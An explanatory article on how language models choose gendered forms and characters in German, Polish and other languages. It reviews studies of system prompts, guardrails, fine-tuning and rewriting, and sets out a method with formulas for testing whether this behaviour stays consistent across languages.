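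Suppose that half the doctors in a model's English stories are women, and the developer wants the same share in German. Of 100 users who write *einen Arzt*, perhaps 30 want a man and 70 have no particular gender in mind. If the model makes half of the doctors women at random, about 15 of the 30 users who wanted a man get a woman instead. The model could meet the developer's target and still give all 30 a man by writing about women for 50 of the other 70 users, but it can't tell from the request which users want a man.

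The model could ask which gender the user means, but if it rarely asks English speakers about a character's gender, it would have to ask German speakers more often. There is a reason for the difference, because *einen Arzt* can mean either a male doctor or a doctor of any gender, while "a doctor" just leaves gender unspecified. A model that follows the same rule in both languages, such as asking whenever a word has two meanings that would change the answer, will therefore ask German speakers more questions. Asking equally often in both languages would mean ignoring an ambiguity that the English phrase lacks.

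A model that follows local usage equally in English and German will produce yet another result, writing differently in each language. English speakers widely accept "they" for a person of unknown gender, so an English story can use it. German has no equally established pronoun, and a story about *ein\*e Ärzt\*in* would strike many readers as odd or political.

The kind of consistency that matters most depends on the task. The share of women is a sensible measure when a model invents people, because any single character can be a man without making the overall pattern lopsided. It is irrelevant to advice about finding *einen guten Arzt* ("a good doctor"), where the request refers to no particular doctor and the dispute is about wording. Asking the user which gender is meant makes most sense when a wrong guess would be hard to correct or would misrepresent a real person, as in a translated review.

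### The dispute over gender-fair language

Supporters of gender-fair language object to the masculine default because it makes women less visible. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, by Alina Wróblewska and Bartosz Żuk, describes the dominance of masculine forms as a kind of discrimination and cites a 2019 Council of Europe recommendation that member states eliminate sexist language. Schmidt and Hess (2026), in *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, add an argument specific to AI. German users often write masculine nouns, models copy them, and some of that text ends up in the training data for later models, which would make inclusive forms rarer still.

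That feedback loop is plausible, but Schmidt and Hess don't test it. The loop also requires models to use more masculine forms than people do, or at least to slow a change that people would otherwise make. In the French comparison of models and human writers, the models' share of masculine generics was no higher than the humans' share.

Supporters also disagree about what should replace the masculine. Wróblewska and Żuk mostly want Polish texts to name women and men, and they avoid the term "gender-neutral" because even *osoba* ("person") is grammatically feminine. Schmidt and Hess prefer German words that don't mark gender, such as *Lehrkraft* ("teacher"). The experiments with human readers suggest that explicit forms are better at making people think of women. But a paired form mentions only two genders, so someone who wants to include nonbinary people may prefer a neutral noun or a gender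 star.

According to Sitaram and colleagues, the Real Academia Española, the Council for German Orthography and Quebec's Office québécois de la langue française all discourage gender-neutral alternatives that have no standard form. The Spanish academy has also argued that using the masculine for a mixed group loses no information about the people in it. Spanish speakers know that *los médicos* can include women, so this is hard to dispute as a description of what the convention permits, but it fits poorly with the French and German experiments on whom readers think of.

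An authority's rejection of the star also doesn't require a model to use the masculine generic. *Ärztinnen und Ärzte* ("female and male doctors") and *Lehrkraft* are both ordinary German and follow the official spelling rules. The rules don't cover whom a model writes about either, so a story about an *Ärztin* called Sabine is as correct as one about an *Arzt* called Thomas.

The strongest practical argument for caution is that many speakers dislike the new forms. Sitaram and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each of 42 languages and dialects to rate their agreement with Microsoft's guidelines for inclusive writing from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2, but 3.7 for German in Germany, 3.8 for German in Switzerland and 3.4 for Hebrew. A Croatian speaker compared the task to installing "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". Others said the changes would produce malformed sentences or make texts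 tiring to read, and some called the masculine plural a common neutral choice in their language.

These ratings are only a rough guide to public opinion, because 76% of the participants had linguistics training and ten people are too few to represent a country. Attitudes can also change. Some Swedish media outlets banned the neutral pronoun *hen* in 2012, and it is now in the dictionary. Sitaram and colleagues take this as evidence that new forms can last, but warn against imposing one language's solutions on another.

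A third position is that a model should write as its user does, answering *Student\*innen* with gender stars and *Studenten* with the masculine. This spares developers from taking sides and respects users who chose a form deliberately, but many users haven't. Someone who types *einen Arzt* may simply have used the most familiar word, so we can't infer from it what they would prefer if offered an alternative. In practice, the policy keeps the masculine as the default for everyone who has never thought about the question.

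It also gives no guidance when a request contains no noun for a person. Models can't always follow an unusual preference. The Verein für geschlechtsneutrales Deutsch, a society for gender-neutral German, recommends the pronoun *en*, but Mewes and colleagues found mixed results for it. A user who chooses *en* may have to correct the model repeatedly, unlike one who chooses *er*.

Finally, some people may want a model's characters to match the real world. If 45% of a country's doctors are women, about 45% of the doctors in the model's stories set there should be too. This standard is measurable, and it doesn't require a model to portray a change that hasn't happened. It works best for something like illustrations in a report on the medical profession, where readers could take the pictures as a description of the profession.

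The case for matching the workforce is weaker in fiction. Users rarely ask for a statistically typical doctor, and matching the workforce would keep almost all nurses female and almost all mechanics male. The model would also need to know which country the user has in mind, since German is an official language in several. Workforce figures describe people, not wording, so a model can't use them to choose between *Ärzte* and *Ärzt\*innen*. Asking a model for realism may not produce it either, as Kazemi and colleagues' scripts showed.

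### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is relevant to this dispute even without a position on the star. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. A request that leaves gender unstated is a small example of such a situation.

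KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or where a mistake would be serious. Earlier versions contained similar advice. The February 2025 version had a guideline to "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants (OpenAI, 2025).

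For a short story, disclosing the assumption is probably better than asking. The model can write about an *Ärztin* and add one sentence offering to change her to a man, so the user gets a story immediately and learns that the model made a choice. But users would soon be annoyed if every answer about a person came with such a note, and the principle doesn't determine whether a character's gender is important enough to mention. A note is easier to justify for a Russian translation of "I was disappointed", because the text will appear under a real person's name.

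Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes another option in the new version of the spec: covering all the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if the model can. This suits a sentence with one ambiguous person, where two translations are enough, but not a novel.

The Spec's style guidance favors the user's own usage. KIberblick reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style would depend more on what users prefer. But the model shouldn't treat a request in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. A single *Student\*innen* in a message to a university office is therefore weak evidence that the user wants gender stars in a letter to a grandmother.

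OpenAI's Model Spec also has a new default on following social norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as part of acting with care, which includes respect for "relevant social and professional norms". This default helps where a norm is clear, for example in an organization that requires paired forms. It doesn't help much in German in general, because people disagree about what the norm should be.

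According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. Opponents of gender-fair language could cite this against a chatbot that adds gender stars nobody requested. Supporters could reply that a chatbot that reads *Arzt* as a man has also decided something privately. The passage is a reason to make either choice visible, but not to prefer one of them.

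Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models and is the final authority on them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. A model trained toward good character has to work out what consideration for a user means when choosing between *Arzt* and *Ärztin*, while a rule about assumptions at least specifies a procedure. Neither kind of document guarantees the intended behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

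### A German system prompt

The simplest way to change a model's default is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer adds before the user's request. Schmidt and Hess tested one for German. They described 50 situations, such as the daily work of someone in a particular profession, and worded each one three ways, with a masculine, a feminine or a neutral noun. They sent the resulting 150 prompts to the small model Mistral 7B with and without the system prompt.

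The system prompt instructed the model to avoid the masculine generic, to prefer forms such as *Studierende* ("students"), which comes from a participle and has no masculine or feminine ending in the plural, and to use equal numbers of women's and men's first names if it used any. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then labelled each answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed, which included starred and paired forms.

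A single instruction raised the share of answers that used neutral or inclusive wording from 12% to 42%, but more than half still didn't avoid gendered forms. The model may have been too small to follow the instruction consistently, and the study doesn't include a newer model for comparison.

However, a second score, the share of answers whose gender matched the prompt's, fell from 47% to 24%. Schmidt and Hess regard this as an expected trade-off, but the score combines changes that users would judge very differently. A neutral answer to a general question about the work of a *Schauspieler* ("actor", masculine) is what the system prompt was meant to produce, whereas the same answer to a question about a *Schauspielerin* ("actress") drops information the user gave.

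Neutral wording can't be the only reason for the fall. A model that answered all 150 prompts neutrally would match the 50 neutral prompts and miss the other 100, and so score 33%, but the actual score was lower. Some answers must have failed to match even neutral prompts, perhaps because the model wrote paired or starred forms, which the judge labelled as mixed. Separate results for the three kinds of prompt would show how often the instruction made the model drop a feminine gender that the user had specified.

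Schmidt and Hess didn't measure whether the answers became less fluent or less useful. When they repeated the labelling, 99% of the labels stayed the same, so the judge was consistent, though not necessarily right. The labels also cover only words, so neither score would have measured whether the instruction about first names changed how many women the model wrote about.

### Guardrails written with native speakers

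Sitaram and colleagues wrote a separate set of longer instructions, which they call guardrails, for each language. They started from Microsoft's style guides and revised them after the survey of native speakers. The German instructions recommend neutral words ending in *-kraft* or *-personal*, and plural nouns such as *Personen*. Because the speakers disagreed sharply about the asterisk, the instructions allow it only sparingly, and only if the user has already used it.

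This compromise doesn't cover the case where no neutral word exists and the user hasn't written an asterisk. The instructions then advise against both the masculine alone and the paired form but give no alternative, so the model would have to rephrase the sentence or break one of the rules.

The test used the invented meeting transcripts described earlier, 20 per language. GPT-4o summarized each one with and without the guardrails, and three native speakers per language scored the summaries in 27 languages and dialects.

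| Average across languages | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

With the guardrails, assumptions fell in 96% of the languages, but mistakes fell in only 54%. Native speakers found slightly more mistakes with the guardrails than without them in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, possibly because a model told to avoid gendered forms may also avoid them for a woman whose gender the transcript gives. The guardrails also tell the model to use the pronouns a real person prefers, so it has to work out which instruction applies in every sentence.

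Quality didn't suffer, at least by this measure. The scorers considered whether a summary covered the main points, identified the participants and was grammatical and fluent. But the three-point scale is coarse, so a slightly stiff summary could still get full marks. Summaries are also an easier task because a model can usually repeat a participant's name instead of choosing a pronoun. Repeating a name in every sentence of a story would make it much harder to read.

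The results don't show that speakers accepted the revised guardrails either. Their ratings of 3.7 for German and 3.4 for Hebrew were for the original style guides, and the quality score excluded gender. Someone who dislikes *Lehrkraft* might give the summary a 2 for quality and still prefer the version with *Lehrer*.

### Training a model to write inclusive Polish

Unlike a system prompt, which has to accompany every request, training changes the model itself. Wróblewska and Żuk trained Polish and multilingual models on 23,532 examples to proofread texts and replace masculine generics. Two annotators rewrote conventional Polish texts, including laws, news and stories, and a third reviewed the results. About 78% of the changes named both genders, in full or with a slash or star, and the rest used neutral or feminine words.

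The task requires a model to decide which nouns to change as well as add endings. It has to change *prawnik* ("lawyer") when the word is generic but keep it when it refers to a man. It must also leave *komitet* ("committee") and *rodzic* ("parent") unchanged. Both are grammatically masculine, but *komitet* doesn't name a person and *rodzic* suits either gender. The model then has to adjust the verbs and adjectives to match.

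The researchers compared the words each model added with those the annotators had added. Precision is the percentage of the model's new words that the annotators also used. Recall is the percentage of the annotators' new words that the model supplied. The F₁ score combines them:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best results came from Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. In the table, "Guidelines" refers to a detailed English system prompt that explains how to write inclusive Polish.

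| Version of Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Original with examples | 1.20 | 5.10 | 1.94 |
| Original with guidelines | 1.73 | 15.34 | 3.11 |
| Trained | 72.68 | 65.09 | 68.68 |
| Trained, with guidelines | 58.67 | 59.24 | 58.95 |

The increase from 0.52 to 68.68 overstates how much the model learned about gender. With the guidelines, the original model supplied about 15% of the required words, but more than 98% of the words it introduced were words the annotators had not used, so it was evidently rewriting or adding much besides the gendered forms. Training taught it to leave the rest of the text alone as well as to make the right changes. The share of required words it supplied still rose from 15% to 65%, a large improvement over instructions alone, though the trained model missed about a third of them.

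The guidelines made the trained model worse, probably because it had already learned what to do. A company that trains a model this way and then adds a long style guide could undo part of the training's benefit.

Training reduced general knowledge only slightly. On a Polish test with about 18,800 questions, accuracy fell from 56.56% to 55.74% after training on proofreading, and to 55.87% in a separate version trained on translation.

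Performance fell more on translation into Polish. Wróblewska and Żuk measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a reference translation. On 456 human-written pairs of texts, the original model scored 41.49 from English into Polish, and the version trained on the larger translation set scored 34.29. From Polish into English, the score rose from 47.60 to 57.27. That makes sense, because translating *szli i szły* (masculine and feminine "they walked") into English mainly requires the model to avoid repeating "they walked".

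BLEU can penalize a good translation that uses a different inclusive form from the reference. But the reference translations were inclusive, so a model that had learned to write inclusive Polish should have had an advantage over one that hadn't. The original model scored highest, at 43.02, when its prompt included the guidelines and a few examples, so by this measure a good prompt worked better than training for translation into Polish.

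The paper nevertheless concludes that training for inclusiveness doesn't compromise translation quality. Its main support is an evaluation of 114 translations, in which a human reader rated those with high BLEU scores as far more complete than those with low scores (4.05 against 1.33 out of 5) but only somewhat more inclusive (4.25 against 3.58). This shows that a bad translation can contain inclusive forms, but not that training preserved quality, and the fall of about seven points suggests that it didn't. The paper attributes the weaker results from a smaller training set to a lack of data, so more or better examples might reduce the loss.

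### Rewriting the finished answer

A separate program can also rewrite a model's finished answer. Wróblewska and Żuk mention systems that produce gender-neutral Italian and Portuguese, and a German system by Amrhein and colleagues, who generated its training examples automatically. A user could switch rewriting on or off without changing the model, which is a practical advantage over training. Someone who wants stars and someone who wants the official spelling could receive the same answer in different forms.

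But a rewriting system may receive only the finished text, which doesn't show what the user left open. If a model has turned *einen Arzt* into Dr. Thomas Weber, the name and the pronoun *er* make it look as if the user requested a man. A well-designed system will leave him unchanged, just as the Polish models had to preserve masculine forms that really referred to men. Even if it changes *die Ärzte* to *Ärztinnen und Ärzte* throughout the story, the main character will remain a man.

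## How to test whether behaviour stays the same across languages

A system prompt, further training or a rewriting program may correct a model's gender default in one language and leave it unchanged in another. Anyone with access to the model can check with a set of matched requests:

1. Choose a behavior to compare, such as the share of women among the people the model names.
2. Write a request that leaves gender open.
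3. In each language with gendered nouns, prepare a masculine, a paired and a neutral wording.
4. Add a language without gendered nouns or pronouns, such as Turkish or Finnish, as a control.
5. Have native speakers check every request.
6. Send each request many times, always in a new conversation.
7. Label the answers by the same rules in every language and compare the results.

### Choosing the behavior

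A model can't keep its wording, the share of women in its answers and its fit with local usage all the same in every language, so the tester has to decide in advance which of these matters. Requests for real people, such as "Name ten scientists", are the easiest to score, but the results partly reflect who is famous, so a test with invented characters is still needed.

Asking users is a better way to decide whether behaviour should stay the same across languages than asking a model what users want. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) surveyed professionals on whether a model should answer the same way in every language or adapt to local circumstances. Among medical respondents, 57% in the United States preferred adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Models playing these professionals overestimated the support for consistency.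 They also reversed the pattern, preferring consistency most often in English (84% for the medical roles) and least often in German (69%). Opinions on medical answers may not carry over to fictional doctors.

### Writing and checking the requests

For the request about scientists, the masculine German version is *Nenne zehn Wissenschaftler* and the paired version is *Nenne zehn Wissenschaftlerinnen und Wissenschaftler*. A neutral version is *Nenne zehn Forschende*, although *Forschende* is closer to "researchers". *Zehn Personen aus der Wissenschaft* ("ten people from science") keeps the meaning but contains the grammatically feminine *Person*. Testing both neutral versions would show whether the neutral wording chosen matters.

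The Turkish request could be *On bilim insanının adını yaz* ("Write the names of ten scientists"). *Bilim insanı* literally means "science person". An older and still common term, *bilim adamı*, means "man of science", so a translator who chose it would make the request gendered even though Turkish has no grammatical gender.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, faced a similar problem with questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?". They told translators to keep each question as ambiguous as the original, even if the result sounded less common. For "parliament", the Hebrew version had to use the general word rather than *Knesset*, which means Israel's parliament. That rule isn't enough for German role nouns, because the closest translation of "scientists" is the masculine *Wissenschaftler*, so the test needs several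 wordings.

Translating test sentences doesn't always work. Mewes and colleagues wrote 129 of their 240 German test sentences from scratch because translations from English would have been unnatural or wouldn't have tested the right thing. Three people then filled in the missing pronouns in 600 finished examples and got every one right, which showed that the sentences were clear.

Translation software can also choose a gender the tester didn't intend. Friedrich and colleagues needed masculine occupation nouns, but their software tended to translate words such as "maid" as feminine. They used a program to search up to 100 alternative translations for one with a masculine noun. These less likely translations were more prone to errors, which made the native speakers' review especially important.

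Human translators make mistakes too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that translation errors explained a significant portion of the wrong answers on a mathematics test translated by people. Another part of the apparent gap between languages came from software that misread the models' answers. The researchers found the bad translations by looking at questions that most strong models got wrong. This method doesn't work for a gender test, because "Marie Curie" and "Albert Einstein" can both be correct answers to the same question. A faulty translation would therefore look like a difference between languages.

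A correct request can be worded in many ways, and the wording can affect the answers. Kazemi and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each script request. The paraphrases' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.93 on a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), though chance variation between answers accounts for some of that. In English and Turkish, a tester can reword a request without changing any gendered form, which helps measure the effect of wording alone. If the results for "Name ten scientists" and "List ten scientists" differ by five percentage points, a five-point difference between two German wordings is weak evidence of an effect of grammatical gender.

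### Two formulas and a worked example

The average share of women for language *L* and wording *w* is

p(L, w) = (1/n) × Σᵢ (xᵢ / mᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *mᵢ* is the number of people named in answer *i*, and *xᵢ* is the number of women among them. The two quantities of interest are differences between such averages:

Within-language effect = p(L, masculine) − p(L, neutral)

Cross-language gap = p(L₁, w₁) − p(L₂, w₂)

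The within-language effect can also use the paired wording in place of the neutral one. The following numbers are invented.

| Request for ten scientists | Average number of women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| German, masculine | 2.0 | 20% |
| German, neutral | 2.6 | 26% |
| German, paired | 3.4 | 34% |
| English | 3.0 | 30% |
| Turkish | 2.4 | 24% |

Within the language, the masculine wording lowers the share of women by 6 points compared with the neutral wording (20 − 26 = −6). Compared with the paired wording, the difference is 14 points (20 − 34 = −14), but 8 of those points come from the paired wording raising the share above the neutral level.

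The gap between masculine German and English is 20 − 30 = −10 points. With the neutral German wording, it shrinks to 26 − 30 = −4 points, so changing the German wording accounts for 6 of the 10 points. Turkish differs from English by 24 − 30 = −6 points even though neither request contains a gendered noun. A tester who compared masculine German only with English might attribute the whole gap to grammar, or, after comparing it only with Turkish and finding a gap of −4 points, might conclude that the masculine hardly matters.

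Real results can mislead in the same way. Böckling and colleagues used FLUX.1 to generate pictures of science and technology groups. The share of women in pictures from masculine German prompts differed by about 30 percentage points from the share with the paired form, but by only 9 from the share with English prompts.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose the true shares are 20% and 30%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every name were independent, the number of names needed for each request would be

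N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these shares, N = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 names, which would take 29 answers of ten names each.

But names in the same answer aren't independent, because the model chooses each one after reading the names it has already written. A list that begins with Newton, Darwin and Einstein may continue with more men, while one that begins with Marie Curie may continue with Rosalind Franklin. Ten names from one answer therefore usually provide less information than ten names from separate answers. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

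1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of names per answer and *ρ* measures how similar in gender the names within an answer are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than names from different answers, and 1 if every answer contains only men or only women. With ten names and an invented *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the tester needs about 812 names, or 82 answers per request. Detecting the smaller difference between 20% and 26% would take about 215 answers.

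A pilot run of 20 or 30 answers gives a rough value for *ρ*. This value can be negative if the model puts about three women in every list, in which case fewer answers are enough. The simplest analysis is to calculate the share of women in each answer and treat the answers, not the names, as the observations. Requesting one scientist at a time would avoid the problem, but the model might then name Einstein almost every time.

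Collecting more answers about scientists doesn't show how a model treats nurses or mechanics. In Kazemi and colleagues' study, the shift between direct answers and scripts ranged from 2.10 points toward men for cooks to 0.78 points toward women for legislators. Adding role nouns is therefore better than repeating one request when the goal is a conclusion about German as a whole. The analysis should then account for similarity among answers about the same noun, as that study did for roles.

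### Neutral answers, double forms and questions

Some answers don't specify gender. Suppose a tester requests 100 stories about a doctor in Turkish and 100 in English. The Turkish stories might have 40 male doctors, 10 female doctors and 50 whose gender isn't specified, while the English stories might have 60 male doctors and 40 female doctors.

| Treatment of open stories | Men in Turkish | Men in English | Gap |
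|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| Count each as half male | 65% | 60% | +5 points |
| Keep them in the total, but not as men | 40% | 60% | −20 points |

The share of male doctors in the Turkish stories is either much higher or much lower than in the English ones, depending on whether the total includes stories that leave the doctor's gender open. Both figures are correct. The one without open stories shows which gender the model prefers when it chooses one, and the one with them shows how often a reader meets a male doctor. A report should give the number of men, women and open cases separately, so that readers can calculate either.

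Leaving out refusals distorted a comparison in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which had models vote yes or no on the same questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. A Mistral model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. If refusals counted as no, the Romansh figure would fall to about 48%. In Kazemi and colleagues' study, by contrast, leaving out scripts without a single identifiable main character barely changed the overall shift toward men, from 0.72 to 0.74 points, because few scripts were excluded.

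Answers that give both forms, such as *ein Arzt oder eine Ärztin*, need their own category. If they were counted as half male and half female, a model that always writes both forms would get the same score as one that writes *Arzt* half the time and *Ärztin* the other half. Doyen and Todirascu kept masculine, inclusive and neutral forms separate even when they ranked models. They placed one model above another only if it was at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Some pairs of models therefore have no ranking, which is reasonable when one uses more neutral nouns and the other more double forms.

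Clarifying questions are usually rare. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but almost always answered it anyway. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of cases.

However, how often a model asks for clarification may depend on the language. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an ambiguous message in six languages: "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?" In German, the model asked for more information in all three runs. In Italian and Romanian, it gave advice without asking. The paper describes the Spanish answers inconsistently, once as advice without a question and once as a set of interpretations with a request for clarification. One message and three runs per language are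 only weak evidence that models ask more often in German. But if they do, dropping the responses that ask for clarification would remove many of the German answers and few of the Italian ones.

When a model asks a clarifying question, a tester can record it and reply with the same sentence every time, such as "I have no preference". The model's next answer shows its default, and the tester can report the number of questions as a separate result.

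### Labelling answers in several languages

For real scientists, a person can look up the gender for each distinct name once and use the same label in every language. Marie Curie then counts as a woman in both the Turkish and German lists, without the need for an automatic judge that works in Turkish.

Stories are harder to label this way, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on matching texts in a total of 25 languages. All the texts were correct reference answers, so a consistent judge would have given the same verdict in each language. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was particularly poor in languages with little training text, and neither larger models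 nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

That average probably makes the judges look worse than they were. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 98% of the answers, yet its kappa was only 0.14. When almost every verdict is the same, a few scattered errors can push kappa close to zero. The judges were also more consistent when choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" than when grading from 1 to 5, which is a reason to keep gender labels simple.

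*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that many relied on a single judge model and trusted its verdicts too readily. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the benefit of a prompting method varies with the judge model, so a prompt that worked for one judge may not work as well for another.

A check of the gender labels should include answers that leave gender open, because those cause the most disagreement. Kazemi and colleagues had two people label 160 scripts, and they agreed on 83%. GPT-4o mini gave the same label as they did in 69 of the 71 scripts where both saw a specific gender. Most disagreements were about whether the text specified a gender. This distinction matters most in languages like Turkish and Yoruba. The people who check the labels should read the original stories, not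 English translations.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tests whether gendered words influence a judge by replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and running the judge again. The two sets of results correlated at about 0.99. This is a good check if the judge rates the quality or tone of an answer, but it can't validate gender labels because it removes the words those labels depend on.

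### Forced choices and irrelevant context

Tests that make a model choose between "he" and "she" are easy to score, but they may not predict what it writes freely. A test meant to predict how a model writes stories should therefore have it write stories. Models that correctly identified who usually does a job still wrote scripts with far more men in Hindi and Yoruba. Kazemi and colleagues also cite an English-language study by Lum and colleagues, which found no correlation between results on such artificial tests and results on more realistic tasks.

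Artificial prompts also tend to appear alone, while real requests usually come with other text. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how much an irrelevant sentence can change a model's choice of gender. They used 360 English sentence templates, each with two people and a missing pronoun. In one, a technician tells a customer that "BLANK could pay in cash". The model had to choose "he" or "she" for the customer, whose gender is unknown.

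The researchers presented each template in five settings: alone, after "The sky is blue", after "North is south", and after a related sentence that used either "he" or "she" for the other person. For example, the model might first read that the technician told the customer "she had finished the repair". This "she" refers to the technician, so it gives no information about the customer's gender. The researchers reversed the order of the two options in half the trials and collected at least 200 valid answers for each setting.

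The five models were gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When the template appeared alone, every model's choices except Gemma's correlated with people's ratings of how female each role seems. After a sentence that referred to another person as "he" or "she", this correlation disappeared in every model except Llama, which still showed a weaker one after "he". In all five models, the other person's pronoun predicted the choice better than the stereotype did. The models tended to repeat that pronoun, and "she" changed their choices more than "he" did. The two unrelated statements generally had less effect.

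Some of this repetition may come from misreading the sentence. When Kumar and colleagues asked the models which of the two people the missing pronoun referred to, the models answered correctly only 45% to 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If a model reads both pronouns as referring to the technician, it is reasonable for it to repeat the first one. The researchers also didn't compare the models with people, so it isn't clear whether people would ignore the extra sentence.

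Kumar and colleagues conclude that in 19% to 52% of template pairs, depending on the model, the effect of context went beyond repetition. This result is less secure than their simpler finding that an irrelevant pronoun changed the models' choices. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs met the criterion when the masculine option came first, but only 3% did when the feminine came first. The published formula also multiplies the separate probabilities of the two pronouns, so the score can never rise above zero, the threshold for a positive result. The researchers presumably used the probability of both pronouns occurring together. The simpler finding doesn't depend on this formula.

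The experiment shows that a default measured on isolated sentences can disappear when one sentence comes before them. It used small models, English sentences and forced choices, so it doesn't show how much a larger model's stories would change. A tester can check whether context changes a default by sending each request both alone and with some ordinary context. In gendered languages, the context must not add a gender. "My colleague is preparing a quiz" requires *mein Kollege* or *meine Kollegin* in German, while "I'm preparing a quiz" is neutral in German (*Ich bereite ein Quiz vor*) and in Polish (*Przygotowuję quiz*), though the Polish past tense would reveal the user's gender.

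Results also depend on whether the tester uses the developer interface or a chat app. Baluta used the developer interface with no system prompt, so no added instructions affected the comparison. In a chat app, the company's system prompt shapes the answers, so claims about the app need to be tested there.

### Consistency on other ambiguous requests

Recent work on ambiguity outside gender offers better ways to compare answers. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) calls a model inconsistent if the same user *u* makes the same request *x* in two languages and the answers differ in meaning:

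M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂)

Keeping the user the same is useful, because a German speaker and an English speaker might want different things. But the definition is too strict for stories or lists of scientists, where two answers in the same language would also differ. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by sampling each factual question 20 times and comparing how often each answer appears. Its measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, also suits the labels "man", "woman" and "open". If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each label in two languages and *A* is their average, then

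JSD = √(½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(Q‖A)), where KL(P‖A) = Σ P log₂(P/A)

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two languages have no label in common. For the invented Turkish and English stories, it is about 0.58. The tester doesn't have to decide whether an open story counts as half male, but the distance doesn't show which language's stories have more men. Two batches of stories in the same language will differ a little by chance, so the distance between them is a baseline.

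A report on gender should give the share of women in each language as well as the gap between languages, because a model can be consistent without being good. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model that answers every factual question correctly is automatically consistent, and therefore separates cases where both answers are right, one is right, or neither is. A list of scientists has no single right answer, but a strong default can also make a model consistent. For example, a model that names only men in every language has a cross-language gap of zero. Among the models that voted in four languages, a version of Grok gave the same answer in all four on 83% of the questions, partly because it voted no at least 83% of the time in each language.

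Mor-Lan and colleagues found that a default can persist even when a model offers several answers. They tested 32 models on 44 questions in 12 languages. Outside English, 50% of responses included the answer for the United States, compared with the 26% expected because some countries share that answer. The most common problem, found in 17.5% of responses, was adding an unnecessary American answer to a correct local one. The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5%. Models trained to follow instructions gave more answers than their base versions, and the American answer was often among the extra ones.

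A model that offers two gendered versions could still treat the masculine as its default, either by always giving the masculine translation first or by writing the full story about a man and only offering to change him to a woman. A test should record which version comes first and which one the user receives in full.
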